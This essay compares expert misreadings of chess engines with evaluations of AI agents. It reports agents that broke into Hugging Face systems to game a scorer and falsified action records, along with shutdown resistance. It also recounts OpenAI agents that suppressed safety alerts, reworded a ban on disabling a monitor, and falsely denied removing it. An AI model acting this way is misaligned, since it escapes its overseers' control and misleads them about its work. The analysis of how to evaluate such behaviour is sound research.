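The second source of evidence is the reasoning the agents wrote down. About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR examined 100 that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system read their transcripts and tagged every reason it found.

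| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts can't show which motive was stronger, because the average agent has between three and four tags. At least 86 of the agents (97 + 89 − 100) have both of the two most common tags. The conclusion depends on a second judgement, in which the AI system picked a primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

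Sampling error would not reverse that order, but tagging mistakes could. If 15 of the 60 agents in the first group belonged in the second, the two groups would be level at 45 each. An error rate of one in four is quite possible, because an agent searching for records of earlier attempts might want to copy an answer or to see how it had been scored, and Wijk and colleagues describe the two motives as often ambiguous. They also had no time to inspect the tags in detail.

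The AI system that did the tagging was also an odd choice for the job. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. A second copy of Sol suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

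The behaviour of one leading agent provides some independent support. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test's targets, and when they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack. One would expect this if the agent was trying to get around the test and was not targeting Hugging Face for its own sake. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

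METR's wording reflects these limits. It says the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and the investigators describe their answers as preliminary. Their conclusion is more likely to be right than the original one, mainly because the agents already had the answers. The 60% and 30% figures add less than their precision suggests. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that later coordinated much of it wrote that old logs "could have novel exploration", which suggests it was looking for anything useful more than following a plan.

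Misunderstood instructions explain the shutdown results but not this case. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found agents writing that the attack was out of bounds, and none concluding that it was a legitimate part of the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

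The agents also rarely wrote about hiding from people. Their efforts at concealment were aimed mostly at the imagined scorer and at automated security checks. A reader as sympathetic as Sol could have missed some exceptions, and METR says that its searches cannot rule them out. (METR also found that at least 96 transcripts contain records of actions that the agents had falsified, all apparently in small tests. The chains of thought look more trustworthy, since the agents discussed cheating openly in them and METR found no attempt to doctor them.)

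The test set impossible tasks, and the agents went looking for information about the scorer because they had a mistaken belief about it. Neither problem would have led to a break-in if the agents had not been willing to cross a line they recognised in order to pass.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents, while doing routine programming, had weakened the company's systems for detecting misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October. Most of the details below come from Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

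The first agent was to search the workplace chat app Slack without posting anything. When the monitoring system stalled, the agent reasoned that the rule against posting did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A subagent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and had them suppressed. It told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

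The second agent was asked to move a program to a new set-up by copying a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the second agent passed the job to a subagent, it changed this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. The second agent and the subagent then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user later asked whether the monitor was gone, the second agent falsely said that it had not removed it.

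According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Both agents may have been overzealous, each applying a real instruction too widely. Neither was attacking anything, so neither had an obvious reason to escape notice. An agent told to send no messages might silence an alert because it counts as a message, just as a calendar reminder does.

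Both agents had the right interpretation and abandoned it. Gemini stopped resisting when the user stated which order took priority. The second OpenAI agent was given an explicit prohibition and made it ambiguous by rewording it. Attributing this to unclear instructions leaves unexplained why the agent made them unclear.

The false denial is even harder to explain as obedience, since no instruction called for it. It could still be an error, because an agent that has handed work to a subagent may be mistaken about what the subagent did. However, both agents had considered the monitor during the job, which makes simple ignorance less likely. People readily take a machine's false statement for a lie, as the students did when the robot Robovie miscounted their items. It is reasonable to suspect a lie here, but one false answer doesn't prove it.

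Such cases are also reported selectively. Programming agents probably drop other requirements too, such as a routine test or a usage counter, but nobody writes a public report about those. If agents drop them as often as they drop monitors, the two cases show carelessness with requirements in general. If they drop monitors more often, something about monitoring is driving the behaviour. OpenAI mentioned several more cases in which agents had launched programs with monitoring turned off, but counting only dropped monitors cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

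OpenAI plans to make that comparison with paired evaluations, to rerun the agents from the same point, and to examine the models' internal activity. Zorz reports that the company had already told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, a precaution that makes sense under either explanation.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned against hastily reading motives into AI behaviour. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

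The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a compound noun, but she could have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project that raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim had often copied signs his teachers had just made.

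Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too freely, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a theory precise enough to establish what would count against their interpretation. The team asked for control conditions, clearer hypotheses and more careful language about what models want or believe, without dismissing the risk of scheming.

The shutdown results support this criticism well. Transcripts of a model sabotaging its own shutdown are as memorable as Washoe's swan, and the explanation that came most easily to mind was a human motive. Control experiments pointed to a simpler explanation. Gemini treated the task as a puzzle, which also resembles Nim's copying, because in both cases the experimenters had unintentionally prompted the behaviour they were studying.

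The language used to explain AI behaviour can still be loose. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". They also suggested a simpler explanation, that the models were imitating patterns in human writing. If imitation rather than solidarity is the cause, the protective behaviour should weaken when the scenario stops resembling a human story about loyalty.

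The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face raise the same question, because many helped other agents to the detriment of their own tasks. One agent called this "altruistic". A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might fully explain the behaviour, but nobody has tested this.

The ape comparison fits the rest of the Hugging Face case less well. METR had nearly all the relevant transcripts instead of a few anecdotes, and the agents planned for days towards a stated goal. Saying that the agents were trying to pass the test requires no subtle theory of mind, but it is still unclear which of several ordinary aims came first.

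### Dismissing real intent as error

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and take a purposeful act for an error, as the masters in Toronto did with Kaissa's rook sacrifice. An evaluator who attributes every bad act to confusion will eventually misjudge an agent that was pursuing a goal.

In AI safety this mistake may cost much more than the reverse. Let p be the probability that an agent really tends to evade its monitors, M the loss from wrongly dismissing this, and F the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The precautions are worthwhile when

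pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If M is fifty times F, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold this low justifies taking precautions on weak evidence, but not believing the accusation. An evaluator who thinks there is a 2% chance of evasion should guard against it and still report that the agent was probably confused.

Harm also does not depend on motive. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems, whether they wanted answers or information about a scorer, and the security staff missed the suppressed alerts, whether or not the agent meant them to. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly classed shutdown as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm, but they did not regard such accidents as minor.

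A critic in the comments under their study rejected the distinction between a survival drive and an unfinished task. The critic argued that almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so an agent can work out afresh in each task that it should avoid shutdown, without any lasting wish to survive. Explicit instructions can suppress this reasoning in cases the developer has foreseen, but nobody can list every case. The critic therefore saw the re-test as evidence of the same danger, described in milder terms.

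One researcher replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can add a limit that takes priority over it, as the successful wording did. A goal that persists from one task to the next might override such a limit. The critic doubted that this would help much and expected these lines of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train agents on longer tasks.

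Events in 2026 have supported the critic on one point: attributing an agent's behaviour to "over-persistence" instead of a motive does not make it harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warned that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The newsletter thezvi described how OpenAI had trained one such model not to give up, and how it kept going even when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Over-persistence is a tendency to put finishing the task above other instructions, which is also what worries people about shutdown.

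The motive still matters for deciding what to fix. If the shutdown results came from unclear orders, developers should write clearer ones. If agents remove monitors because they are careless with requirements, better checks on all their work would help, but if they tend specifically to evade monitoring, their training would need to change. Clearer orders would have done little at Hugging Face, where the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

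Motive also matters for predicting what an agent will do next. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how those motives arose from training. The terms of METR's own Hugging Face investigation left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

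## How often experts misread machines, and what corrected them

Nobody knows how often experts misread machines. No published source lists a machine's strange moves together with what experts thought of each one at the time, and most of the well-known cases became famous because somebody turned out to be wrong. The best partial evidence comes from Deep Blue's builders, and it suggests that how often experts misread a machine depends heavily on how well it plays. Two other cases help offset the bias toward expert mistakes. In one, experts disagreed about a sacrifice for years, and in the other, a grandmaster correctly explained a blunder within days.

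### Deep Junior's bishop sacrifice, 2003

In early 2003, Kasparov played a six-game match in New York against Deep Junior, a program by Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky. In game five, he had White in a quiet position when the program played 10...Bxh2+, giving up a bishop for a pawn beside his king. After 11.Kxh2 Ng4+ 12.Kg3 Qg5, his king was exposed to Black's queen and knight. Only 16.g3 would later have kept the game going. Kasparov thought for more than half an hour, chose 16.Bxh7+ instead, and drew by repetition on move 19.

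Observers disagreed about whether the sacrifice was deep or merely bold. In notes written the same day and reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Junior 2003*, Kurt Utzinger first wondered if it was "only one of those speculative moves" typical of the program, and ended by praising "a great game". ChessBase's *Kasparov-Deep Junior draw after stunning sacrifice* (2003) also called the move speculative, and reported that most other programs at first favored White after 16.g3.

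Bushinsky denied that the program was speculative by nature. Kasparov analysed the game with his team and called the move a good sacrifice, according to FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference* (2003). He thought White "might be a little better" but was under a lot of pressure.

Later engine analysis was less favorable to the sacrifice. Laskos (2017), in *Sack busted*, ran Stockfish for more than five hours on the position after the bishop's capture. It examined about 110 billion positions and scored White at +1.07. Its main line was 16.g3, with the king escaping to e1. In *Retro Test Position*, a forum thread started by Kirk, another user had concluded that the sacrifice loses against a top engine.

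The sacrifice was probably unsound, although a score of about one pawn doesn't prove that White wins. Laskos acknowledged that it was also hard to refute at the board, so Kasparov's assessment holds up fairly well. The most likely cause is a quirk in how Deep Junior evaluated the attack. It rated its position as satisfactory throughout the game while other programs rated White's position as better, so it apparently gave the attack a higher value than they did.

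### A blunder explained in four days

On 23 January 2021, Leela lost a game to Stockfish in the final of a leading engine championship after an uncharacteristic blunder. Four days later, Sadler (2021) published a diagnosis, *Anatomy of a blunder*. He ran his own copy of Leela on the critical positions, using a program that shows how the engine divides its search among the possible moves.

Like AlphaZero, Leela normally plays the move it has examined most. On move 78, Sadler's copy devoted 98.9% of its search to 78...Kh8, which put the king on a vulnerable square, and about 0.1% to the rook move that Stockfish recommended. Two moves later, the tournament version spent only ten seconds and 1.8 million positions on 80...Bd7, which loses to the knight sacrifice 81.Nf5. Sadler's copy needed 8.4 million positions to find that sacrifice. At the tournament version's speed of about 180,000 positions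 a second, this would have taken

8,400,000 / 180,000 ≈ 47 seconds.

Sadler also found out why Leela had rejected the knight sacrifice. After searching only 16,000 positions, his copy had found a clever defence and searched no further. The defence fails to 84.Qg5, which offers White's queen for nothing. Leela's network assigns such moves a low probability, so the search hardly examines them.

Sadler used human terms when he wrote that Leela suffered from "tunnel vision" and rushed its moves, but he had position counts to support both descriptions. He had less support for suggesting that Leela was "perhaps seeking to keep time in reserve", because an engine's clock routine can produce a fast move without that aim. His own copy of Leela was also a different version on weaker hardware, so he had to assume it would behave like the one he was describing.

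Sadler had an easier task than the masters in Toronto. Stockfish's reply had already shown that the move was a blunder, so he only had to find the cause.

### The cases side by side

| System | Behaviour | Expert reading | True cause | Direction of error | What corrected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaissa, 1977 | Gave up a rook | Bug | Search found a forced mate | Under-reading | Programmers made it play the expected move | In print within five months |
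| Deep Blue, 1997, game one | Random rook move | Deep calculation (probably) | Bug in the timing code | Over-reading | The makers' own account | Hours inside IBM, five years in print |
| Deep Blue, game two | Passed up pawns, played 37.Be4 | Hidden grandmaster | Search and evaluation | Under-reading (a person got the credit) | Other engines | About 20 years for Kasparov |
| Deep Blue, game two, last move | Allowed a draw | Machine had ruled out a draw | Search stopped too soon | Over-reading | Overnight analysis with engines | One day |
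| Deep Junior, 2003 | Bishop sacrifice | Brilliant or speculative | Evaluation favoured the attack (probably) | Mild over-reading by some | A stronger engine | Up to 14 years |
| Engines in a team game, 2014 | Scored a winning check as 0.00 | Proven draw | Search not deep enough | Over-reading | Longer analysis | After the game |
| AlphaGo, 2016, game two | Surprising moves | Errors | Sound judgement | Under-reading | The rest of the game | Same day |
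| AlphaGo, 2016, game four | Pointless-looking moves | Errors or deep strategy | Misjudged position, then desperate tries | Over-reading by some, at most | The result and DeepMind's figures | Same day |
| Leela, 2018–2020 | Shuffled in won positions | Caution, a bug or (in jest) mockery | Training ignored the speed of a win | Both | Explanations and a new network output | A year or two |
| Leela, 2021 | Blundered against Stockfish | Too little search | Too little search | None | No correction needed | Diagnosis in four days |
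| AI models, 2025 | Resisted shutdown | Wish to survive | Mostly conflicting instructions | Over-reading | Re-runs with clearer orders | Within the year |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Broke into Hugging Face | Theft of solutions | Probably a search for scoring information | Wrong motive | Written reasoning | Weeks |
| OpenAI agents, October 2026 | Weakened their monitoring | Overzealousness or evasion | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing yet | Still open |

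Only one of the thirteen rows, Deep Blue's random rook move, involves a clear bug. In seven, the program did what people had built or trained it to do, but its search stopped too early or its objective or evaluation produced an odd result. An expert who considers only deep strategy and broken code will therefore miss the most common cause in the table.

The same expert can misjudge a machine in either direction. In game two, Kasparov underrated Deep Blue at move 37 and overrated it at move 45. He had reason to expect such uneven play. Newborn reports in *Beyond Deep Blue* (2011) that in 1996 Kasparov said the machine's strength varied from move to move between a rating of 3000, better than any human, and "maybe 2300".

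The chess cases are also easier to settle than those involving AI agents. Researchers can usually use a stronger engine to check whether a move was good, but they have no comparable test for an agent's motive.

### Why the famous cases give no rate

The table can't be used to calculate an error rate, because journalists rarely report correct readings. Suppose that experts correctly explain 99% of 10,000 strange moves, and that journalists write up half of the misreadings but only one in a thousand of the correct readings. The journalists would publish about 50 stories on misreadings and 10 on correct readings. Someone who knew only those stories would conclude that experts are wrong five times out of six.

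Newborn comes closest to a tally of expert misreadings. He goes through Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, numbering the machine's glitches and pointing out the moves that experts criticised. But experts can criticise a move without misreading it, so a count of misreadings would also need to include what the critics thought had caused each move and whether they were right. He also warns that criticising a player stronger than the best humans "is often a mistake".

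Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, gave a rough idea of how many strange moves Deep Blue made. In the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), published a week after the match, he compared Deep Blue's moves with those of the commercial engine Fritz. Fritz reproduced 80% of them within a minute or so and most of the rest in six to eight hours. It never found "a handful", perhaps 1%, even with hints.

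Deep Blue made about 260 moves in the match, so Fritz did not find about 50 of them quickly, and it never found two or three. Only about four of Deep Blue's moves have become famous. This suggests most of its unusual moves did not lead to a memorable misreading, although a move that Fritz is slow to find may not surprise a grandmaster.

Friedel concluded that Deep Blue's programming contained something special, and he wanted it for Fritz. The article doesn't identify the moves that Fritz never found. They may have included the random rook move from game one, since another engine would have no reason to choose it, in which case Friedel was partly admiring the result of a bug.

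Ten years later, a reader named Wolff Morrow made a similar comparison for game two alone and sent it to Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster on the Deep Blue team. Fritz 10 chose a different move from Deep Blue's in only three of 45 cases: 26.f4, 36.axb5 and the final 45.Ra6. Each difference had a different cause. The final move was a mistake, and 36.axb5 was one of two good ways to carry out the same plan.

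The pawn move 26.f4 came from Benjamin's work with the machine. Benjamin (2007), in *Wolff Morrow*, explained that he had spent a lot of time trying to get Deep Blue to use "levers", pawn advances that open a blocked position. The team may have set their value unusually high to make sure Deep Blue played them. Morrow recalled that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called the move "simply superb". If so, Seirawan was admiring a grandmaster's idea that the team had programmed in before the match.

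### What the Deep Blue team found in its own program

The best evidence of how often experts misread machines comes from Murray Campbell's 2005 interview with the Computer History Museum. He recalled that many moves his team took for bugs turned out to be forced. This happened more often as the programs improved, until a strange move was "almost always" sound. The people who misread these moves had built the program, and Campbell was a strong amateur player.

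Benjamin was a much stronger player, but he made the same kind of mistake. Campbell said Benjamin came in every day, played the machine, and sent the team notes on moves he found suspicious. Sometimes the search or the evaluation was at fault, and sometimes "it isn't a stupid move and it's his mistake".

Many of Benjamin's suspicions were justified. He told the New York Times that Deep Blue always exchanged pawns too early when the exchange opened a column for a rook. The remedy was to give the program credit for having the rook in place before the column opened. Campbell spent most of his time tracking down the causes of such moves.

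Campbell's two recollections, that strange moves were almost always good and that Benjamin kept finding bad ones, concern different sets of moves. Campbell's "almost always" applies to moves from programs that the team had already debugged. Benjamin was looking for weaknesses in a program still under development, and his notes covered moves that it was only considering.

The recollections also provide much more evidence about under-reading than about over-reading. The team investigated moves it distrusted, so it discovered when its distrust was mistaken. If a faulty move had impressed everyone, no one would have had reason to investigate it, and the mistake would not appear in Campbell's account.

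Deep Blue did have serious faults. In early 1997, tests of the new hardware showed that it was registering a queen that wasn't on the board, and the team needed two weeks to fix this. The bug that caused the random rook move was still in the program when the match began.

Benjamin filled notebooks with his observations. If they survive and someone can match each entry with what the team found, they would give a better estimate of an expert's error rate than anything published. The estimate would still cover only one grandmaster, who had been told to look for faults.

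### When it makes sense to assume depth

An invented example shows why the quality of the machine matters. Suppose that 19 of every 20 strange moves by a strong engine are sound and the other comes from a bug, and that the figures are reversed for a weak engine. An observer who always assumes that a strange move is sound will be right 19 times in 20 about the strong engine but only once in 20 about the weak one, and the results are reversed for an observer who always assumes a bug.

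| Engine | Sound moves per 1,000 strange ones | Bugs | Always assuming depth is right | Always assuming a bug is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 950 | 50 | 95% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Weak | 50 | 950 | 5% of the time | 95% of the time |

The first observer knows nothing about chess but still reads the strong engine very well, except for its bugs, all of which the observer misreads. The same habit is almost always a mistake with the weak engine.

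Now add an expert who looks at each move and judges it correctly 80% of the time, whether it is sound or a bug. With the strong engine, this expert is right about 800 moves out of 1,000, fewer than the observer who always assumes depth. The expert calls 190 sound moves and 40 real bugs faulty, so the chance that a move called faulty really is a bug is only

40 / (190 + 40) ≈ 17%.

With the weak engine, the expert calls 760 bugs and 10 sound moves faulty, so about 99% of those verdicts are right. With a stronger engine, the same verdict from an equally skilled expert is probably wrong.

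Campbell's team probably went through a similar change. They had learned to recognise bugs in weaker programs, where a move that looked senseless often was, and the same instinct misled them more often as Deep Blue improved.

The expert's suspicion is still a useful reason to investigate. Checking the 230 suspicious moves would uncover 40 of the 50 bugs, while the observer who always assumes a move is deep would find none. The Deep Blue team used Benjamin's notes this way. Even rare bugs matter to a developer, though a spectator loses little by missing one.

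The example also makes two of the famous misreadings look more reasonable. Programs failed so often at Toronto that it was sensible to assume a bug, though that assumption was wrong about Kaissa's rook sacrifice. If Kasparov's team, twenty years later, assumed there was depth behind Deep Blue's play, that was sensible too, because the machine had become very strong and outsiders couldn't know that its timing code had been failing for a month. Campbell advised an opponent to play reasonable moves and not to model the machine at all.

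### Which corrections worked, and for whom

Re-running the program has usually been the fastest way for outsiders to learn why it did something. Sadler needed four days, and Google DeepMind's re-test of the shutdown results appeared in the same year as the original report. Re-running is also persuasive because others can repeat the test or check the result by hand, as they could with Kaissa's mate. But it requires a working copy, so it was not an option for Deep Blue after IBM dismantled the machine.

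People who can see the machine's logs can correct a misreading even faster. In game two of the 1996 match, Feng-hsiung Hsu misread Deep Blue's screen and played the wrong sixth move on the board. Newborn writes that Campbell, who was watching in another room, noticed after Kasparov's reply and rushed in to tell the arbiter, who reset the position. Without the machine's output, people might have tried to explain the move as Deep Blue's choice.

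Outsiders have been harder to convince with logs. In the comments under Albert Silver's 2015 article on game two, Benjamin wrote that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the 1997 match. This seems to conflict with reports that IBM refused to release them to him. But if Benjamin is right, Kasparov remained suspicious for years after seeing them. Benjamin also told the readers that none of them would understand the logs. One replied that IBM could have shown the essential parts and explained them, so that people who did understand could respond.

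The organisers of the Deep Junior match found a partial solution that protected the team's secrets while giving outsiders a way to detect interference. In ChessBase's *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do* (2003), Bushinsky said that a committee of experts had received the exact program and its logs so that it could recreate the moves. The committee also saw the program's evaluations during the games.

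The public saw none of this, and Bushinsky thought much of the commentary was "way off" as a result. He complained that commentators ridiculed the program's quiet moves while praising Kasparov's as subtle. During game four, someone from Kasparov's camp accused the programmers of torturing him in a clearly drawn position, although the program's score was very positive. But showing the scores would have created a different problem. Bushinsky observed that people who see an evaluation tend to believe it after a while, and Deep Junior's was probably too optimistic about its sacrifice.

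Stronger engines are a slow way to correct a misreading because someone has to build them first, but they eventually convinced Kasparov about game two. Several of Silver's readers discounted the engines' agreement with Deep Blue, objecting that modern programs use better methods and so don't show what Deep Blue could have found in 1997. Rebel 8.0 is better evidence against this objection because it predates the match.

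Kasparov had some evidence of this kind within a week. His adviser, Friedel, reported that Fritz had reproduced nearly all of Deep Blue's moves despite being a thousand times less powerful. Friedel took the few remaining moves as evidence of good programming. Kasparov told the same newspaper, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

Only Deep Blue's makers could reveal the bug in game one, because nobody could reproduce a random move on a dismantled machine. Hsu described the bug in his 2002 book, and Slashdot's *Behind Deep Blue*, a review from the same year, retold the story. According to the review, Kasparov's team spent all night trying to find out why Deep Blue had played the move. This is more likely to be true because the review appeared ten years before Nate Silver based a theory on the story.

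Yet the disclosure hardly spread. Even Hyatt forgot it, and in 2012 Finley presented the bug to a wide audience as a revelation.

Kasparov did once accept the Deep Blue team's explanation. The machine crashed during the 1996 match, and the team restarted it without having fully explained to him that this could happen. Campbell recalled that Kasparov took it badly at first but was understanding once the team explained. Kasparov later won the match, which may have made the explanation easier to believe.

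## How evaluators can test a reading of an agent that outperforms them

Experiments corrected most of the chess misreadings, as when Kaissa's programmers made it play the move everyone had expected. Evaluators of AI agents can work in a similar way, though every step is harder with an agent than with a chess engine. They can write down the possible explanations, re-run the episode, change one factor at a time, read the records made during the episode, and look for an independent way to check the explanations.

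### Deciding what each explanation predicts

Suppose a user asks a programming agent to make a program faster, and the agent deletes one of the program's tests. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts that a different change would stop the deletion.

| Explanation | Why the agent deleted the test | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Another test covers the same code, so this one only costs time | Remove the other test |
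| Quirk | Training rewarded a high share of passed tests, and this one was failing | Make the test pass |
| Bug | A clean-up script deleted the wrong file | Run the agent without the script |
| Misread instruction | The agent took "faster" to include the tests | Tell it to keep every test |

The evaluator should fill in the last column before running any test, because people can fit a story to almost any result they have already seen. The list of explanations also has to include a fault. Kasparov's team reportedly considered three explanations for Deep Blue's random rook move, and all three assumed the machine had a purpose.

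Some changes separate the explanations poorly. An order to keep every test will correct a misreading, but it may also suppress a quirk. Say the four explanations start out equally likely, and the order stops the deletions 90% of the time if the agent misread its instructions and 30% of the time otherwise. If the deletions stop, the probability of a misreading is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 50%.

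The result leaves an even chance that something else was wrong, even though it looks like confirmation. The shutdown experiments that relied on clearer orders have the same weakness. Making the test pass is more informative because it should make a difference only if the quirk is the cause.

### Re-running an agent

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator can learn little from a single re-run. If an agent deletes the test in 30% of runs, five re-runs will include no deletions about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so five re-runs without a deletion aren't enough to dismiss the original episode as a glitch.

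The evaluator also has to recreate the situation the agent was in. A chess position takes a minute to set up, but an agent's situation includes files, websites and messages from other agents. Nobody could easily rebuild, for example, the message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were using before some of them attacked Hugging Face. Unlike Stockfish, an agent may also behave differently because it suspects a test, as Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown message suggested.

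### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

Deep Blue's log recorded the scores that selected its moves. A language model, by contrast, writes a chain of thought before answering, and this text affects the answer, but so do calculations inside the network that never appear as text. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often the reasoning of 12 models with public weights acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information planted in the question's metadata, for a total of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

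The figures depend on the method used to classify the text. Young also applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. METR's investigators faced a similar problem when they had an AI system tag the motives of the Hugging Face attackers.

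Which text the evaluator sees also matters. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That may read too much into the difference, since a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, embarrassing or not.

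*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete and not unfaithful. Its researchers sampled the same model many times and counted how often at least one of several attempts mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, one small model reached almost 90% for a hint attributed to a professor. If every question behaved alike, a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would get there, since

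1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

An evaluator can learn more by reading the reasoning from several re-runs than by studying one transcript closely. But for hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, more re-runs made little difference.

Multiple-choice questions may also make written reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can often answer them without writing anything down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade a monitor when the task requires written reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned over days and coordinated by message, so much of their plan had to be written down. That is a reason to trust their transcripts more than Young's percentages suggest. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also finds that even in grade-school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, and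 more often on harder problems.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests how well one model can judge another's reasoning on difficult physics questions, cites evidence that the benefit of seeing the reasoning changes substantially with the reader's ability. An evaluator weaker than the agent may therefore gain less from the transcript, despite needing the most help.

Training can make an agent's written reasoning a worse record of how it reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a finding that rewarding only correct answers during training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, as Young describes them, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exploiting a reward is a typical quirk, so finding no trace of a quirk in the written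 reasoning is very weak evidence that the agent doesn't have one.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a network instead of relying on the model's own account. In an early example, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They asked whether its network works out future moves even with the search switched off, or only applies rules of thumb. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers, so the researchers had specific places to look.

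The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that spoiled the solution. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the altered position. If the network's choice of move changed a lot, it had been using information stored at that square.

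The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's second move would land. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in the tenth layer cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in each puzzle cut the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. A simple classifier trained to identify the landing square from the network's numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random settings.

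When researchers changed the network's supposed plan, its move changed too, which is much better evidence of planning than a commentator's impression. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh ply. Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line, and that disrupting the squares of one line often made it switch to another. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

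Evaluators can't tell what the network will play just by finding a plan inside it, though. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out Leela's top move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

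The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety was sometimes right.

An observer who saw only the quiet move would wrongly conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice, while one who saw only the look-ahead would wrongly expect the network to play it. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of Leela's search, and on these puzzles that search gave the right move 93.1% of its attention on average. Sandmann and colleagues think that a habit that serves the network well in ordinary positions carried over to positions where it does harm. The code ran as written, so the failure isn't a bug in the usual sense, and it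 isn't a quirk either. Evaluators should include this kind of misapplied habit among their possible explanations.

These methods are harder to apply to an agent's motives. Jenner and colleagues looked for a known solution in a known place, and they excluded puzzles the network got wrong because they could not tell which of the many wrong lines to look for. An evaluator who wants to know why an agent removed a monitor has no known answer to look for and no equivalent of the board's 64 squares to search.

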